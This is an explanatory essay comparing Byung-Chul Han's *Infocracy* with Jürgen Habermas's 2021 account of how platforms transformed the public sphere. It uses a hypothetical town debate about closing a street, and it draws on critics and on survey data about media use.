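# Byung-Chul Han and Jürgen Habermas on the digital public sphere

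## The public sphere, communicative action and the two books

The public sphere is the space between civil society and the state in which citizens form opinions on common matters by discussing them. Newspapers, broadcasters, town meetings and social media all belong to it when people use them for that purpose. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who published a history of the public sphere in 1962, did much to establish the term in political theory. In August 2021 he returned to the subject to examine how online platforms had changed it. The same year, the philosopher Byung-Chul Han published *Infocracy*, a short book in which he uses Habermas's theory to argue that digital communication is ending public discourse.

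Habermas, born in 1929, belonged to the Frankfurt School, the circle of social critics associated with the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. In 1964 he took over Max Horkheimer's university chair. He died on 14 March 2026, as Mazumdar (2026) notes in the tribute *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*. Han, born in Seoul in 1959, studied metallurgy in Korea before moving to Germany, where he earned a doctorate with a dissertation on Martin Heidegger and later taught at the Berlin University of the Arts. He writes short, aphoristic books for a wide readership, the best known of which is *The Burnout Society*.

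### The reading public and its decline

Habermas's first book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962, English translation 1989), traces the rise and fall of the public sphere. Under kings and princes, publicity had meant rulers displaying their splendour to subjects who had no say. From around 1700, first in England, a different kind of public formed as people read Defoe's *Review* and Swift's *Examiner* and discussed them in clubs and coffee houses, at home and in the street. According to the American philosopher Nancy Fraser's summary in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere* (2007), novels and letters had prepared them for this by teaching private people to picture themselves as members of a public.

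Habermas cared as much about how people talked as about where they met. They could raise any question of general concern, they were supposed to set rank aside, and the opinion they formed could oppose the state. After the revolutions of the late eighteenth century, constitutions gave legal force to the preconditions for such discussion, including free speech, a free press and the right of assembly.

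The public sphere began to decline in the late nineteenth century. Kellner's *Habermas, the Public Sphere, and Democracy* explains that large companies came to control the press and took on political functions, while the state reached further into private life. This blurred the line between public and private on which the public sphere depended. Habermas called the process "refeudalization" because publicity was turning back into display. Parties and firms used advertising consultants to stage opinions for an audience, and polls replaced the opinion that people had once formed by arguing. Kellner quotes Habermas's remark that "even arguments are transmuted into symbols", which an audience can identify with but cannot answer. Habermas thought the form of broadcasting made this worse, because readers could put a journal down and argue about it with others, while listeners and viewers lost the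 distance they needed to speak up and contradict. He softened his view in 2021, writing that he had probably been too sceptical about early consumer society in what felt like the authoritarian climate of Konrad Adenauer's West Germany.

Habermas wrote the study to qualify for a professorship, but Frankfurt did not accept it, so he submitted it in Marburg. Accounts of Frankfurt's reasons differ. According to the sociologist Craig Calhoun, as cited by Kellner, Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno found the study too uncritical of liberal democracy. According to the historian Rolf Wiggershaus, Adorno would have liked to accept it, but Horkheimer thought Habermas too radical.

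The lasting complaint is closer to the first. White men with property dominated the public of the coffee houses. Women and workers were largely missing from it and argued about common affairs in their own circles, which the 1962 book passes over. Oskar Negt and Alexander Kluge made the point about workers in 1972, and Fraser widened it in 1991. She denied that people of unequal standing can set their inequality aside and deliberate "as if" they were peers, and argued that subordinate groups gain more of a voice by forming their own "counterpublics" than by joining a single forum on other people's terms. She also objected to the prevailing view of what counts as a public matter, since feminists had needed to fight to move the boundary between public and private.

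Habermas conceded some of this in 1992, writing that he had "underestimated" the publics outside the bourgeoisie and that a plebeian public had been in conflict with the dominant one from the beginning. He added that he should have made it clearer that he was constructing an ideal type, a deliberately simplified model for analysis, and was not trying to restore a lost golden age. In *Between Facts and Norms*, his book on law and democracy from the same year, he treated social equality and political voice as dependent on each other, using the women's movement as a leading example. Fraser leaves it open whether this fully answers the critics.

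The objection weakens Habermas's history more than his standard, because anyone who faults the coffee houses for shutting out women is relying on Habermas's own principle that a public sphere should include everybody. But if most people were never included, a theorist who holds that television or the smartphone destroyed the public sphere must say when it was intact, and for whom. Habermas is careful about this. He wrote in 2021 that, by democratic standards, both the reach and the quality of public debate had been "anything but satisfactory" before digitalisation. Han is less careful, and in *Infocracia* (Han, 2022), the Spanish edition of his book, he retells the 1962 history with its reading public and its corrupting broadcasters but leaves out the objection.

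Fraser later also criticized both her own work and Habermas's for assuming a public with one territory, one state, one national press and usually one language. That assumption was already becoming harder to defend when she wrote in 2007, and communication networks that cross national borders make it harder still.

### A street closed to cars

*The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) describes people arguing but doesn't develop a theory of what arguing is. Habermas supplied one in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), and Han takes most of his vocabulary from that book and related writings. By communicative action, Habermas means speaking with others to reach an understanding, not merely to get one's way.

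A town is considering closing Mill Lane, a shopping street, to cars. At a public meeting, a resident named Ruth says the council should close it because drivers injured eleven pedestrians there last year. She is vouching that her statement about the injuries is true, that closing the street would be right, and that she is sincere. Habermas calls these validity claims. Speakers usually make them implicitly, and must defend them if somebody objects. The claims correspond to three "worlds" that speakers can refer to: the objective world of facts, the social world of shared norms, and the subjective world of a person's thoughts and feelings.

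Tom, who runs the bakery, challenges the number in the first claim. Ruth shows him the police record, and he points out that four of the eleven accidents happened at the junction with the main road, which would stay open. Ruth concedes those four but replies that seven is still more than on any other street in town.

Leila, who lives one street over, accepts that the seven injuries happened but still objects, because the cars will now pass her door. She thinks it unfair to make one street safer at the expense of the next. Police records can't show whether this is fair, so Ruth needs a principle that Leila could also accept. She suggests that the town should protect people where the danger is greatest and then spread the burden. On that basis, she adds a lower speed limit on Leila's street to her proposal.

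Then Tom asks whether Ruth cares about pedestrians at all. She owns a café on Mill Lane, and without cars she could put tables outside. Tom is challenging her sincerity, and neither statistics nor principles help much in answering him. Ruth can admit the interest and say that she would support the closure even if the council banned outdoor tables. She can then give evidence of her sincerity by speaking in favour of such a ban when somebody proposes it. Even if Tom's suspicion is right, it does not undermine the count of seven injuries, because a doubt about one claim does not refute the others.

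Ruth could also have tried to get the street closed by using a figure she knew was false, or by threatening to withdraw her café's money from the town festival. Either might have worked, but she would have been steering her neighbours, and any agreement would have rested on the lie or the threat.

Communicative rationality is the rationality of claims that people can criticise, defend with reasons and correct. Ruth's first figure was wrong, but her position was still rational in this sense because she offered it for checking and changed it when the check showed an error. Habermas ties reasoning to learning because a statement open to criticism is also open to improvement. A neighbour who had the right number but treated every question about it as an insult to his family would be less rational.

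Everyone at the meeting took for granted that injuries are bad, that a police record is decent evidence, that the chair decides who speaks next and that the council has authority over the road. These beliefs are part of the lifeworld, the shared background of assumptions and practices that speakers rely on without noticing. The concept comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience as people live it, and Sabau (2025) describes the lifeworld as experience "lived spontaneously, without conscious reflection". Any single part of this background can become a topic of debate. If Tom accused the police of inventing accidents, the town would have to argue about the police, but it would do so by relying on things everyone still accepted, such as the hospital's records or the word of the people who were hurt. If Ruth and Tom shared no background at all, neither could appeal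 to anything the other accepted.

The meeting may well end without agreement, in a vote that Leila loses. Habermas thought that readers often misunderstood him on this point. "To argue is to contradict", he wrote in *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation of the Political Public Sphere* (2022), the English version of the August 2021 essay. There he measures public debate by the quality of people's contributions and calls consensus among the public unattainable in any case. He presupposes agreement only on the constitution, which gives Leila a reason to accept the result for now and the right to reopen the matter later. Fraser's objection applies in Mill Lane too, because a cleaner who works nights and never hears of the meeting makes no validity claims there.

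Residents of a town can meet in one hall to settle a question about a street, but the citizens of a country cannot all meet. Someone therefore has to select the claims that deserve general attention, check them and distribute them to people who will never see one another. In Habermas's account, journalists did most of that work. The arguments he and Han made in 2021 centre on what happens when platforms take over the distribution.

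### The dates of the texts

The original publication dates suggest that Habermas's book was not an answer to Han's *Infocracy*. Readers who know only the English editions could easily think it was, because Han's book appeared in English in 2022 and Habermas's in 2023.

Han's argument is older than either book. In 2013 he published an essay whose German title means "Digital rationality and the end of communicative action", and the two halves of that title are the headings of two of the five chapters of *Infocracy*. In the book he added a more recent source, an interview with Habermas in the first 2020 issue of the social science journal *Leviathan*. Han quotes Habermas's admission there that he did not know what in the digital world could do the job of the large political publics that had existed since the eighteenth century and were now crumbling. The interview is the latest text by Habermas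 in Han's notes, where the other citations of Habermas are to the 1962 book and works of the 1980s. Han also notes that he consulted two web pages on 13 June 2021, so he was still working on the book then.

Habermas's essay came out in August 2021 in a special issue of the same journal, according to Hofmann's *Political Deliberation vs. Social Media Branding in Crisis-Prone Capitalist Democracies* (2023). The month Han's book came out is less certain. Matthes & Seitz, the Berlin publisher, gives only the year for *Infocracy* (2021), as does a library record for the German edition, *Infokratie* (2021). Han was still consulting web pages in mid-June, so the book must have come out between then and the end of December, within about five months of Habermas's essay.

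Nothing in either text suggests that Habermas or Han was replying to the other. Habermas's reference list has no work by Han, and apart from Habermas's own writings, the only title it shares with Han's notes is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. Habermas explained that he had been busy with other subjects for years and had followed the literature only selectively, until the editors of the special issue, Martin Seeliger and Sebastian Sevignani, persuaded him to return to the theme. Han declared that the 1962 book needed a thorough revision because it dealt only with electronic mass media, apparently unaware that Habermas was about to publish one.

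The later editions changed little. In September 2022 the German publisher Suhrkamp published Habermas's 108-page book, whose title translates as *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics*. The first chapter is the essay with minor changes, and Hofmann traces the other two to a 2018 interview and a preface Habermas wrote for a volume published in 2022. The essay appeared in English in the journal *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2022, and Polity published the whole book in English in October 2023, according to Habermas Forum's *Out now in English*. Polity had already published Daniel Steuer's translation of Han in 2022.

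## Han's argument that digital communication ends public discourse

### Power that people experience as freedom

Han opens *Infocracy* with a theory of power and turns to public debate only in the second chapter. He starts from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how prisons and factories made people obedient by isolating them, drilling their bodies and making them aware that they might be watched. Han thinks this form of rule has been displaced by what he calls the information regime, in which information processed by algorithms and AI determines social, economic and political processes. Isolation does not serve this regime, because it depends on the data people produce when they post, search and send messages. Nobody has to force them to do so, since they think of it as expressing themselves.

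The feeling of freedom therefore keeps the regime in place. Han writes that "when freedom and surveillance coincide, domination becomes complete". Many of his examples come from the home, such as a robot vacuum cleaner that maps the flat and a bed with sensors that record its owner's sleep. He also describes influencers, whose followers seek out the kind of advertising they would block anywhere else. He expects no revolt because people find the regime so convenient.

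This theory is hard to test because users' complaints about surveillance and their reports of feeling free both support it. In Han's account, the regime works through people's feeling of freedom. Sánchez Lorda (2026), in *Between Critique and Determinism*, likens the argument to the Marxist idea of false consciousness and objects that it leaves people no room to use platforms for their own purposes. As a counterexample, she cites the sociologist Manuel Castells's research on how protesters in the Arab Spring, Occupy Wall Street and the Spanish Indignados movement used the internet to organise.

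### From the three-hour speech to the touchscreen

In the second chapter, a history of media, Han credits the printed book with teaching people to follow a long, ordered argument. His best example is an 1854 debate between the American politicians Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas spoke for three hours, Lincoln had three hours to reply, and Douglas then spoke for another hour. The more famous Lincoln–Douglas debates, with shorter speeches, came in 1858. Han admires the audience's concentration. The example shows that people were prepared to listen for most of a day, but it can't show how well they weighed what they heard.

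Han's account of television follows Habermas and the American media critic Neil Postman. He compares television's passive viewers to an amphitheatre audience, for whom candidates had to perform well. The smartphone ended this passivity, because its users send as well as receive. Postman had warned that people were amusing themselves to death, and Han says they now communicate themselves to death. Election campaigns, which television had turned into shows, have become information wars in which bots, trolls and memes spread falsehoods at almost no cost.

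Han objects above all that information no longer passes through a public space. "It is produced in private spaces and is sent to private spaces", he writes. His clearest example is political advertising tailored to psychological profiles. Suppose the campaign to close Mill Lane to cars promised shopkeepers new parking on the next street, and promised Leila, who lives on that street, that no extra cars would come. Nobody at the town meeting could point out the contradiction, because nobody would have seen both messages. Han concludes that a society divided in this way can no longer observe itself.

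Han is less consistent about the period before digital media. In the second chapter, he argues that the amphitheatre of the mass media makes people passive and immature. In the third, he regrets its loss because it focused a whole population's attention on the same issues. Both claims may be true of television, but together they make the break between mass media and digital media less sharp than his sequence of book, television and smartphone suggests.

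Han also argues that digital communication is too fast for discourse, because information is interesting only while it is new and discourse takes time. Ruth had to fetch the police record, and Tom had to read it before he could correct her. A rumour of thirty deaths would have spread through the town before she reached the police station. Emotion is also faster than reasoning, and memes contain no supporting reasons. Han borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that people in an information society can at best behave intelligently, meaning that they pursue quick success. To behave rationally, they would also have to consider the past and the future.

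Han infers from this that any attempt to fight false information with truth must fail, which is too strong. A late correction may persuade fewer people, but councils, courts and parliaments decide on their own timetables. People who believe a false number on the evening it spreads can still reject it three weeks later, provided they are willing to listen to the correction. Han's third chapter is about why they might not be.

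### The inability to listen

Han takes from the political theorist Hannah Arendt the idea that a person forms a political opinion by considering a matter from the standpoints of people who are absent. He combines this with Habermas's point that anyone who makes a validity claim must be prepared for someone to contest it. An opinion held without considering other people's objections contributes nothing to a discussion, however often it is repeated. Han believes that this awareness of others is vanishing, a process he calls the "disappearance of the other".

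He adds that people can discuss an opinion only if they can separate it from their identity. When Ruth gave up four of her eleven accidents, she lost part of an argument. If she had built a following online as the woman who exposed the eleven accidents, she would have lost much more by making the same concession.

Han gives the personalisation of search results and news feeds only a minimal role in the break-up of the public. He blames an "inability to listen" that begins offline, in a society of isolated people absorbed in themselves. Tononi (2024), in *Democracy and Information in the Age of Digitalization*, reports this correctly, but readers often assume that Han blames algorithms. Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, argued in 2011 that personalisation encloses each user in a filter bubble, a narrowed view of the world assembled from whatever the user already likes. Han explains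 this theory at length, partly in the first person, before rejecting it. Sánchez Lorda quotes one of these explanatory passages, which begins "The longer I surf the internet", as Han's own argument, and praises his acuity about filter bubbles. Sabau, who draws on Han, also lists algorithmic personalisation among the causes of tribalism online.

Han had held this view since his 2013 essay on digital rationality. De Simone (2016), who reviewed the Italian edition, reports that Han argued the internet is too varied for anyone to personalise it thoroughly, and that Twitter users follow people whose remarks they can hardly control. Suetzl (2017), in *Beyond the Digital Swarm?*, likewise says that Han attributes the decline of the public to a force that scatters users, whereas Pariser saw their horizons narrowing.

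If Pariser is right, a platform could repair much of the damage by changing how it ranks posts, but if Han is right, people would listen to each other no more than before even with a perfectly balanced feed. A finding that few people live in filter bubbles would count against Pariser's explanation but not Han's.

Han thinks that members of what he calls digital tribes come across facts that contradict their beliefs but ignore them, because they use information to confirm who they are. Suppose Tom had joined an online group convinced that the council wanted to ruin small shops. He would see the police record like everyone else, but he could lose his place in the group if he accepted it. Han writes in the book that among such people "discourse is thus replaced with belief and confession" (quoted in Salvo's *The Digital Demons in Democracy*). He finds tribes mainly on the right, where he believes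 the need for identity is greatest, though he accuses left-wing identity politics of the same refusal to argue.

### How much citizens must share

Han attributes the appeal of tribes to the loss of a common lifeworld. He claims that a lifeworld can stay intact only in a relatively homogeneous society whose members share values and cultural traditions. Globalisation was already dissolving these traditions, and digital networks have sped this up, so people build substitutes online. In *All That Is Solid Melts Into Information*, he told Gardels, the editor of the magazine *Noema*, that democracy requires "binding values and ideals, and shared convictions".

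Habermas draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same loss. Han treats diversity as an obstacle to discourse, but Habermas argues in his August 2021 essay that the more citizens' ways of life differ, the more their public deliberation has to make up for the background consensus they lack. Han supports his view by quoting a passage from a book Habermas published in 1985. The passage describes speakers who meet face to face and draw on a common stock of cultural assumptions. Han adds the claim that a whole society must therefore be homogeneous.

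The meeting about Mill Lane needed only a few shared assumptions, such as some trust in the police record and in the council's authority. Its participants could have belonged to different religions and voted for different parties. Han's worry is serious where people no longer share even these few assumptions, and one group rejects the police, the hospital and the witnesses all at once. But people who share every custom could lose trust in the police just as easily, so homogeneity would not protect a town from this.

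### Data in place of argument

Algorithms become central only in the fourth chapter, where Han considers what might replace a public discussion that no longer works. He describes dataism as the belief that enough data can explain and steer society without discussion. He calls its form of reason digital rationality, because computation on data replaces argument.

Han quotes two living writers as evidence that people think this way. The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma wrote in *General Will 2.0* (2014) that society had become too complex, and information too vast, for individuals to process. He argued that citizens could no longer even assume that they belonged to the same community, so the public sphere that Arendt and Habermas held up as an ideal did not exist. Alex Pentland, who directed the Human Dynamics Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more confident. In *Social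 Physics* (2014) he hoped that data on millions of human exchanges would give a god's-eye view of society, which could help contain pandemics, save energy and reduce crime. Pentland equipped people with "sociometers", sensors that recorded their behaviour, including their body language. He argued that researchers could derive rules of human behaviour by observation, as they do with monkeys or bees, and wanted to stop treating the individual as the basic unit of rationality.

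A dataist council would not need a meeting about Mill Lane, because it would feed accident reports, phone locations and shop takings into a model that predicts injuries and traffic with the street open and with it closed. The model would probably locate the four accidents at the junction from the start, without Tom's help. Han grants that such systems correct their own mistakes, but he argues that they learn differently from people: "Digital rationality replaces discursive learning with machine learning." In discursive learning, people improve an argument by answering objections. A machine-learning system instead improves by reducing a measured error.

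Leila's complaint about fairness is an example of what is lost, because no prediction error corresponds to it. Somebody has to decide how much the traffic past her door should count against seven injuries, and once that weight is in the model, the result looks like a calculation. The residents had argued mostly about that weight, and Ruth thought of the lower speed limit only because of that argument.

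It is harder to say how many people actually want government by data. Sánchez Lorda remarks that Han never specifies who the dataists are. Han puts many of their views hypothetically, with phrases such as "They would argue that". He presents the boldest claims, that parties will disappear and that experts and computer scientists will replace politicians, in this form and without a quotation. The passages he takes from Pentland support total observation and the prediction of behaviour, but they don't call for an end to elections. In one of them, Pentland even names the lack of a consensus on how to balance personal and social values as an obstacle. Data alone would not settle that question, which is one for public discussion.

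### Rousseau as the first dataist

Han identifies Jean-Jacques Rousseau as an eighteenth-century precursor of these views. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau distinguished the will of all, which adds up private interests, from the general will, which concerns only the common interest. He proposed deriving the general will from the will of all by letting the pluses and minuses of the private wills cancel out.

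A simple model with made-up numbers shows how this could work. Suppose closing Mill Lane is worth 2 points of safety to each person. Ruth gains a further 5 from her café tables, Tom loses 4 in trade and Leila loses 1 because of the traffic. If each reports a total without consulting the others, the reports are +7, −2 and +1. The private gains and losses cancel (5 − 4 − 1 = 0), so the average report is 2, which is the common interest. If Tom talks to Leila first and she adopts his estimate, the reports become +7, −2 and −2, and the average falls to 1, below the common interest. The model depends on private gains and losses adding up to zero, which they may not do in real life.

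By this logic, communication distorts the general will, so Rousseau wanted citizens to form their opinions without communicating. He also wanted no factions in the state, because a faction replaces many small differences with a few large ones. Han calls Rousseau the first dataist because, in his modern version of the argument, more varied data produces a truer general will and discussion only gets in the way.

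The label fits Rousseau's distrust of discussion, but Rousseau wanted each citizen to give an opinion on a public question. A system that infers what people want from their purchases and movements does not collect these opinions. Tom may drive down Mill Lane every morning and still think the council should close it.

Han was once more open to the idea. In 2013, as De Simone shows, he used the same reading of Rousseau to ask whether a rationality without discourse might produce more justice and democracy than Habermas's kind. He argued that discussion excludes people who cannot take part in it, whereas data could include everyone who leaves a trace online, even recluses who avoid all public space. He also suggested that party democracy might be ending and could give way to a more direct form. By 2021 he was attributing the prediction that parties would end to the dataists, and he dismissed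 real-time digital democracy as a complete illusion. Some of the views he attributes to them are therefore close to ones he had tried out himself, which may explain why he can state them so fluently without quoting anybody.

### Facts, narrative and consensus

In the last chapter, Han argues that a liar still respects the difference between true and false, because he has to know the truth to hide it. Even the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* forges old newspapers so that the record will agree with the party. Han thinks Donald Trump, by contrast, is "indifferent towards factual truth", and that this indifference has spread. Han calls it a new nihilism, a loss of belief in facts as such. Arendt thought facts were stubborn, but Han replies that they no longer are, because digital technology can produce any image or record at will, whereas a photograph on film showed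 that something had really been there.

Han, however, uses "truth" to mean more than facts. He also means a convention that holds society together, an idea he takes from Nietzsche, and a narrative that gives people meaning and orientation. He says that even thorough fact-checking cannot restore truth, because information accumulates without forming a narrative. But he also describes conspiracy theories as small narratives that provide meaning and remove uncertainty, so by this standard they would seem to qualify as truth. The problem with conspiracy theories is that they get the facts wrong. Facts matter even when they don't give anyone's life meaning, as the debate about Mill Lane depends on whether the seven injuries happened.

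Han says that for Habermas truth is the promise of reaching a reasonable consensus, and adds that such truth secures social cohesion by removing ambivalence. His source is Habermas's essay on theories of truth from the early 1970s. Habermas later revised the theory, and by the end of the 1990s he accepted that a statement could win agreement under the best conditions of discussion and still be false. By 2021 he did not expect the public to reach consensus at all, so by his standard lasting disagreement is not a sign that discourse is ending. He would be troubled by a meeting at which nobody felt obliged to answer a speaker, and on that point he and Han are close.

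The chapter closes with *parrhesia*, the ancient Greek term for frank speech at personal risk, which Foucault discussed in his last lectures. Han holds that democracy needs people who use their right to speak in order to tell the truth, as Socrates did, even though it led to his execution. But he doubts that this courage still achieves anything, because the noise of information now drowns out the speaker.

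### Critics, defenders and Han's later statements

Pibernat Vila argues in *La engañosa idea de la infocracia* ("The misleading idea of infocracy") that Han proposes no improvements because of how he treats technology. In her view, he writes about it as if it were a natural phenomenon, without asking which social and economic relations produced it. Han says that power now depends on access to information and no longer on owning the means of production. She answers that large corporations own the information, so ownership matters as much as ever, and that information doesn't make political decisions on its own. She is a little hard on Han, who ties the information regime to surveillance capitalism on his first page. But her objection identifies a real gap in *Infocracy*, where Han writes a good deal about what smartphones do to people and very little about who could have made different decisions.

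Sánchez Lorda regrets that Han offers no empirical evidence and never says which model of democracy he has in mind. The second omission affects the whole argument, because someone who thinks democracy means replacing governments peacefully through elections could accept much of what Han says about discourse and still deny that democracy is ending.

Han's defenders value him more as a critic of power than as an observer of media. Suetzl, writing before *Infocracy* appeared, rejected the labels "apocalyptic" and "pop philosophy" for Han's work. He argued that it has philosophical foundations and that, unlike Postman's successors, Han connects digital communication with a critique of neoliberalism. But he found Han least convincing when nostalgic, as in the many sentences about what people "no longer" do. Tononi calls *Infocracy*'s vision too pessimistic at times but a good guide to the crucial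 issues. Reyes (2026) tries to supply the politics missing from Han's work by assembling Han's scattered remarks into a "negative politics".

Han's standing has grown outside universities. Noema's *The Antidote To Digital Disconnectivity* presented him as a thinker for the times. On 24 October 2025 he received Spain's Princess of Asturias Award for Communication and Humanities. The jury, which Fanni quotes in a review of *Infocracy*, praised his ability to communicate new ideas precisely and directly.

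Han has sometimes sounded more hopeful in conversation than in the book. He told Gardels that he was not completely pessimistic, that people might develop new narratives without hierarchies, and that art and shared rituals could help rebuild communities. But his diagnosis has stayed the same. The Portuguese public broadcaster RTP reported that at a literary festival in Porto in the summer of 2026, he again warned that social media put democracy at risk by fragmenting reality (*Byung-Chul Han vê democracia em risco com as redes sociais*, 2026).

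## Habermas's account of platforms and how it differs from Han's

### Why a democracy needs deliberation

Habermas builds his 2021 essay on the old question of why people should obey a law they voted against. Kings could claim that God had appointed them, but a pluralistic society has no shared religion to appeal to, so its decisions must get their legitimacy from how citizens reach them. Habermas requires that everyone a decision may affect be able to take part as an equal, and that the decision depend on a prior discussion of the relevant information, proposals and objections. He calls this deliberative politics. A town vote on Mill Lane without any debate would have given Leila a vote but no reason to think the result sensible, while a debate among traffic engineers behind closed doors might have produced a sensible result but given her no part in it.

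Habermas calls deliberative politics an existential precondition of any democracy in a pluralistic society, not "a far-fetched ideal against which sordid reality must be measured". He argues that when citizens vote, they assume that votes count equally, that officials mostly act honestly and that there is a fair chance of revising a bad decision later. People act on these assumptions even though reality often falls short of them, and a democracy depends on their doing so. If institutions openly contradict the assumptions for long enough, people stop acting on them. Habermas partly explains the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 in this way. He thinks Trump's call met with such a furious response because political elites had disappointed many citizens' legitimate expectations for decades.

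In *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere?*, the sociologist Simon Susen (2023) doubts that a sizeable share of citizens have ever been convinced of constitutional principles, because most people have more practical things to worry about. But Habermas's argument requires only an implicit belief in them. Someone who complains that a party broke its promises already assumes that votes should have consequences, even if she has never read the constitution.

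Habermas also gives public debate a limited role. It prepares voters for elections, while parliaments, governments and courts make the binding decisions under rules designed for argument. The quality of that preparation depends largely on journalists, and platforms have changed the conditions in which journalists work.

### From readers to authors

Habermas describes a platform as a blank space that connects its users with one another. A newspaper produces its articles, employs editors to check them and answers for what it prints, whereas anybody can publish on a platform without an editor's approval. He sees in this openness the old promise that everyone could join the public sphere. He mentions the women who protested against Alexander Lukashenko in Belarus as people who used platforms well, but radical right-wing networks have used them too.

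Platforms also weaken the press. Newspapers carry advertisements, whereas platforms collect the data users leave behind and exploit it to target advertising at individuals. As print circulation falls, so does advertising revenue, and digital editions are hard to sell to readers who can find news online for free. Publishers cut staff and start competing for attention on the platforms' terms. Habermas relies here on the media researchers Otfried Jarren and Renate Fischer, who describe newsrooms turning from places of political debate into centres for coordinating content. As a result, even people who don't use social networks may be reading worse newspapers.

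The most original part of the essay concerns how users see the public sphere. People used to apply different standards to a private letter, which could be careless or unfair, and a printed article, which had to satisfy an editor and an audience of strangers. Posts on social media also reach strangers, yet many people write them as they would write a letter. Habermas calls the online spaces where this happens semi-public, meaning neither private nor fully public, and says they confirm their members' views and shut out dissent. Social media thus obscure which standard applies. According to the political theorist Markus Patberg in *Digital Fragmentation*, this confusion matters because citizens owe nobody a justification for their private choices but do owe one when they call for a decision that will bind everyone.

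Suppose the local newspaper reports on the Mill Lane meeting, and the members of Tom's online group read the article as propaganda from the other side. The council's assurance that it listened to everyone sounds hypocritical to them. They now see the meeting as one more rival faction rather than the place where the whole town argues. Habermas fears this change of perception more than the number of false stories, because it leaves people unable to tell which stories are false. He believes that under Trump's first presidency almost half of Americans had stopped exchanging claims that others could criticise, though he cites no measurement of this.

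### What the surveys measured

Habermas first cites a study of media use that the German public broadcasters ARD and ZDF have run since 1964. Printed newspapers and magazines reached 60% of people in 2005 but 22% in 2020, and their reach among those aged 14 to 29 fell from 40% to 6%. Readers spent an average of 38 minutes a day on newspapers alone in 1980, but only 15 minutes on newspapers and magazines together in 2020. The decline began before the internet, however. Habermas dates the start of daily newspapers' losses to the arrival of television, and their reach fell from 69% of people in 1964 to 33% in 2015.

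His second source is the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. At the end of 2019, interviewers in the EU's then 28 member countries asked people for their main sources of information on national politics, and respondents could evidently name several. Television came first with 77%, followed by the internet in general (49%), radio (40%), print (36%) and social media (20%). Social media had gained four points in a year, but Habermas concluded that television and radio were, for the time being, still giving at least three-quarters of the electorate reliable and sufficiently diverse political information. The survey recorded only where people said they got their information, so it can't show that the information was reliable. Many respondents had doubts: 41% did not believe that their national media were free from political and economic influence, and 79% said they had come across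 distorted or false news.

Newer German figures show a slower decline. Gattringer (2025), in *Nutzungsdynamik im deutschen Medienmarkt abgeschwächt*, reports on the 2025 edition of the ARD and ZDF study, for which interviewers asked 2,512 people what they had used the day before. Print use had stabilised, and traditional television and radio still had the widest reach. The study found that 54% had read some edited text, but this figure includes digital texts and, for younger people, school reading, so it does not show that print has recovered from 22%. In the 2026 edition, YouTube reached 71% of people aged 14 and over, compared with 56% for ARD's streaming services and 51% for ZDF's, according to Hesse (2026), in *ARD und ZDF erreichen weiterhin Millionen Menschen täglich*. YouTube's figure includes people who watched videos other than news.

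The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks more directly about news. In its 2025 survey, 43% of German news users called traditional television their most important source, and 42% named online sources, including social media, podcasts and AI chatbots, according to heise online's *Internet closely beaten* (2025). Leibniz-HBI, the Hamburg institute that runs the German part of the survey, reports in *News Consumption through Social Media Is Increasing* that 36% of German internet users got news through social media in 2026. Only 13% of respondents trusted the news they found there, while 46% trusted most news in general. These figures suggest that most users don't treat their feeds as the truth, although the small group that worries Habermas could be an exception.

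Across the 48 markets in the 2026 survey, social and video platforms overtook television as a source of news for the first time. The trade site DigiconAsia reports that 54% of respondents had used them for news in the past week. The platforms took the lead because use of television and news websites fell. In 2021, both were above 60%, while the platforms were at 56% (Press Gazette, 2026). People do rely on the platforms more heavily, however, as the share who call them their main source of news rose from 22% to 30% between 2021 and 2026.

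None of these figures measures how well people argue. Habermas says that the quality of deliberation is hard to measure even in a parliamentary committee, let alone a whole country, and he calls his own conclusions "educated conjectures". He also admits that the data to test his central hypothesis are lacking. To test it, researchers would have to find people who get their news almost entirely from social media and ask whether they still see public debate as open to everyone. A list of news sources can't identify them, because a person who names social media may also watch the television news every evening.

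Susen finds it baffling that Habermas calls the effect on public debate an open question when he argues throughout the essay that platforms have damaged it. Susen has a point, since Habermas also writes of a "desolate cacophony" of echo chambers as though it were an established fact. The essay is more convincing when read as a set of reflections and hypotheses, as its title describes it.

### Where Habermas and Han agree and differ

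Habermas and Han both think democracy needs citizens who expose their opinions to objections. They describe people retreating into groups that protect their identity, and connect this retreat with surveillance capitalism. For both, the greatest danger is that the difference between true and false stops mattering in public debate, which is worse than any particular lie. Neither relies mainly on Pariser's filter bubble to explain the retreat. Habermas does criticise algorithmic control, but in his account a growing minority use platforms to withdraw from a confusing mass of voices, so these users are partly responsible for their own isolation.

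Han thinks the cause is that people absorbed in themselves cannot listen. Habermas instead blames two developments that happened at the same time. Companies began to exploit the internet commercially just as neoliberal policies, which deregulated markets and limited what governments could do, spread around the world. He gives digital media only a limited role alongside inequality. Poorer citizens stop voting when elections bring no visible improvement in their lives. Parties then neglect them because they cast few votes, which gives them another reason not to vote. Populist movements have recently brought many of them back to the polls, but as opponents of the whole system. Before they joined any online group, such voters may already have concluded that public debate ignores them.

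Susen rightly warns that a correlation between poor living conditions and abstention does not prove that one causes the other, though Habermas does describe a way it could. Richard Foster's complaint in Oxford Political Review's *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere and Deliberative Politics* is less fair. He writes that Habermas does not acknowledge broader causes of social disintegration, but Habermas devotes a whole section of his essay to them.

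If Habermas is right, the same platforms should do less damage in a country with little inequality and strong public broadcasters. Han's theory gives no reason to expect this. Germany may offer a partial test, because a state treaty in force since December 2025 requires ARD and ZDF to save money and run fewer channels. The Reuters Institute notes that the news channel Tagesschau24 will close at the end of 2026.

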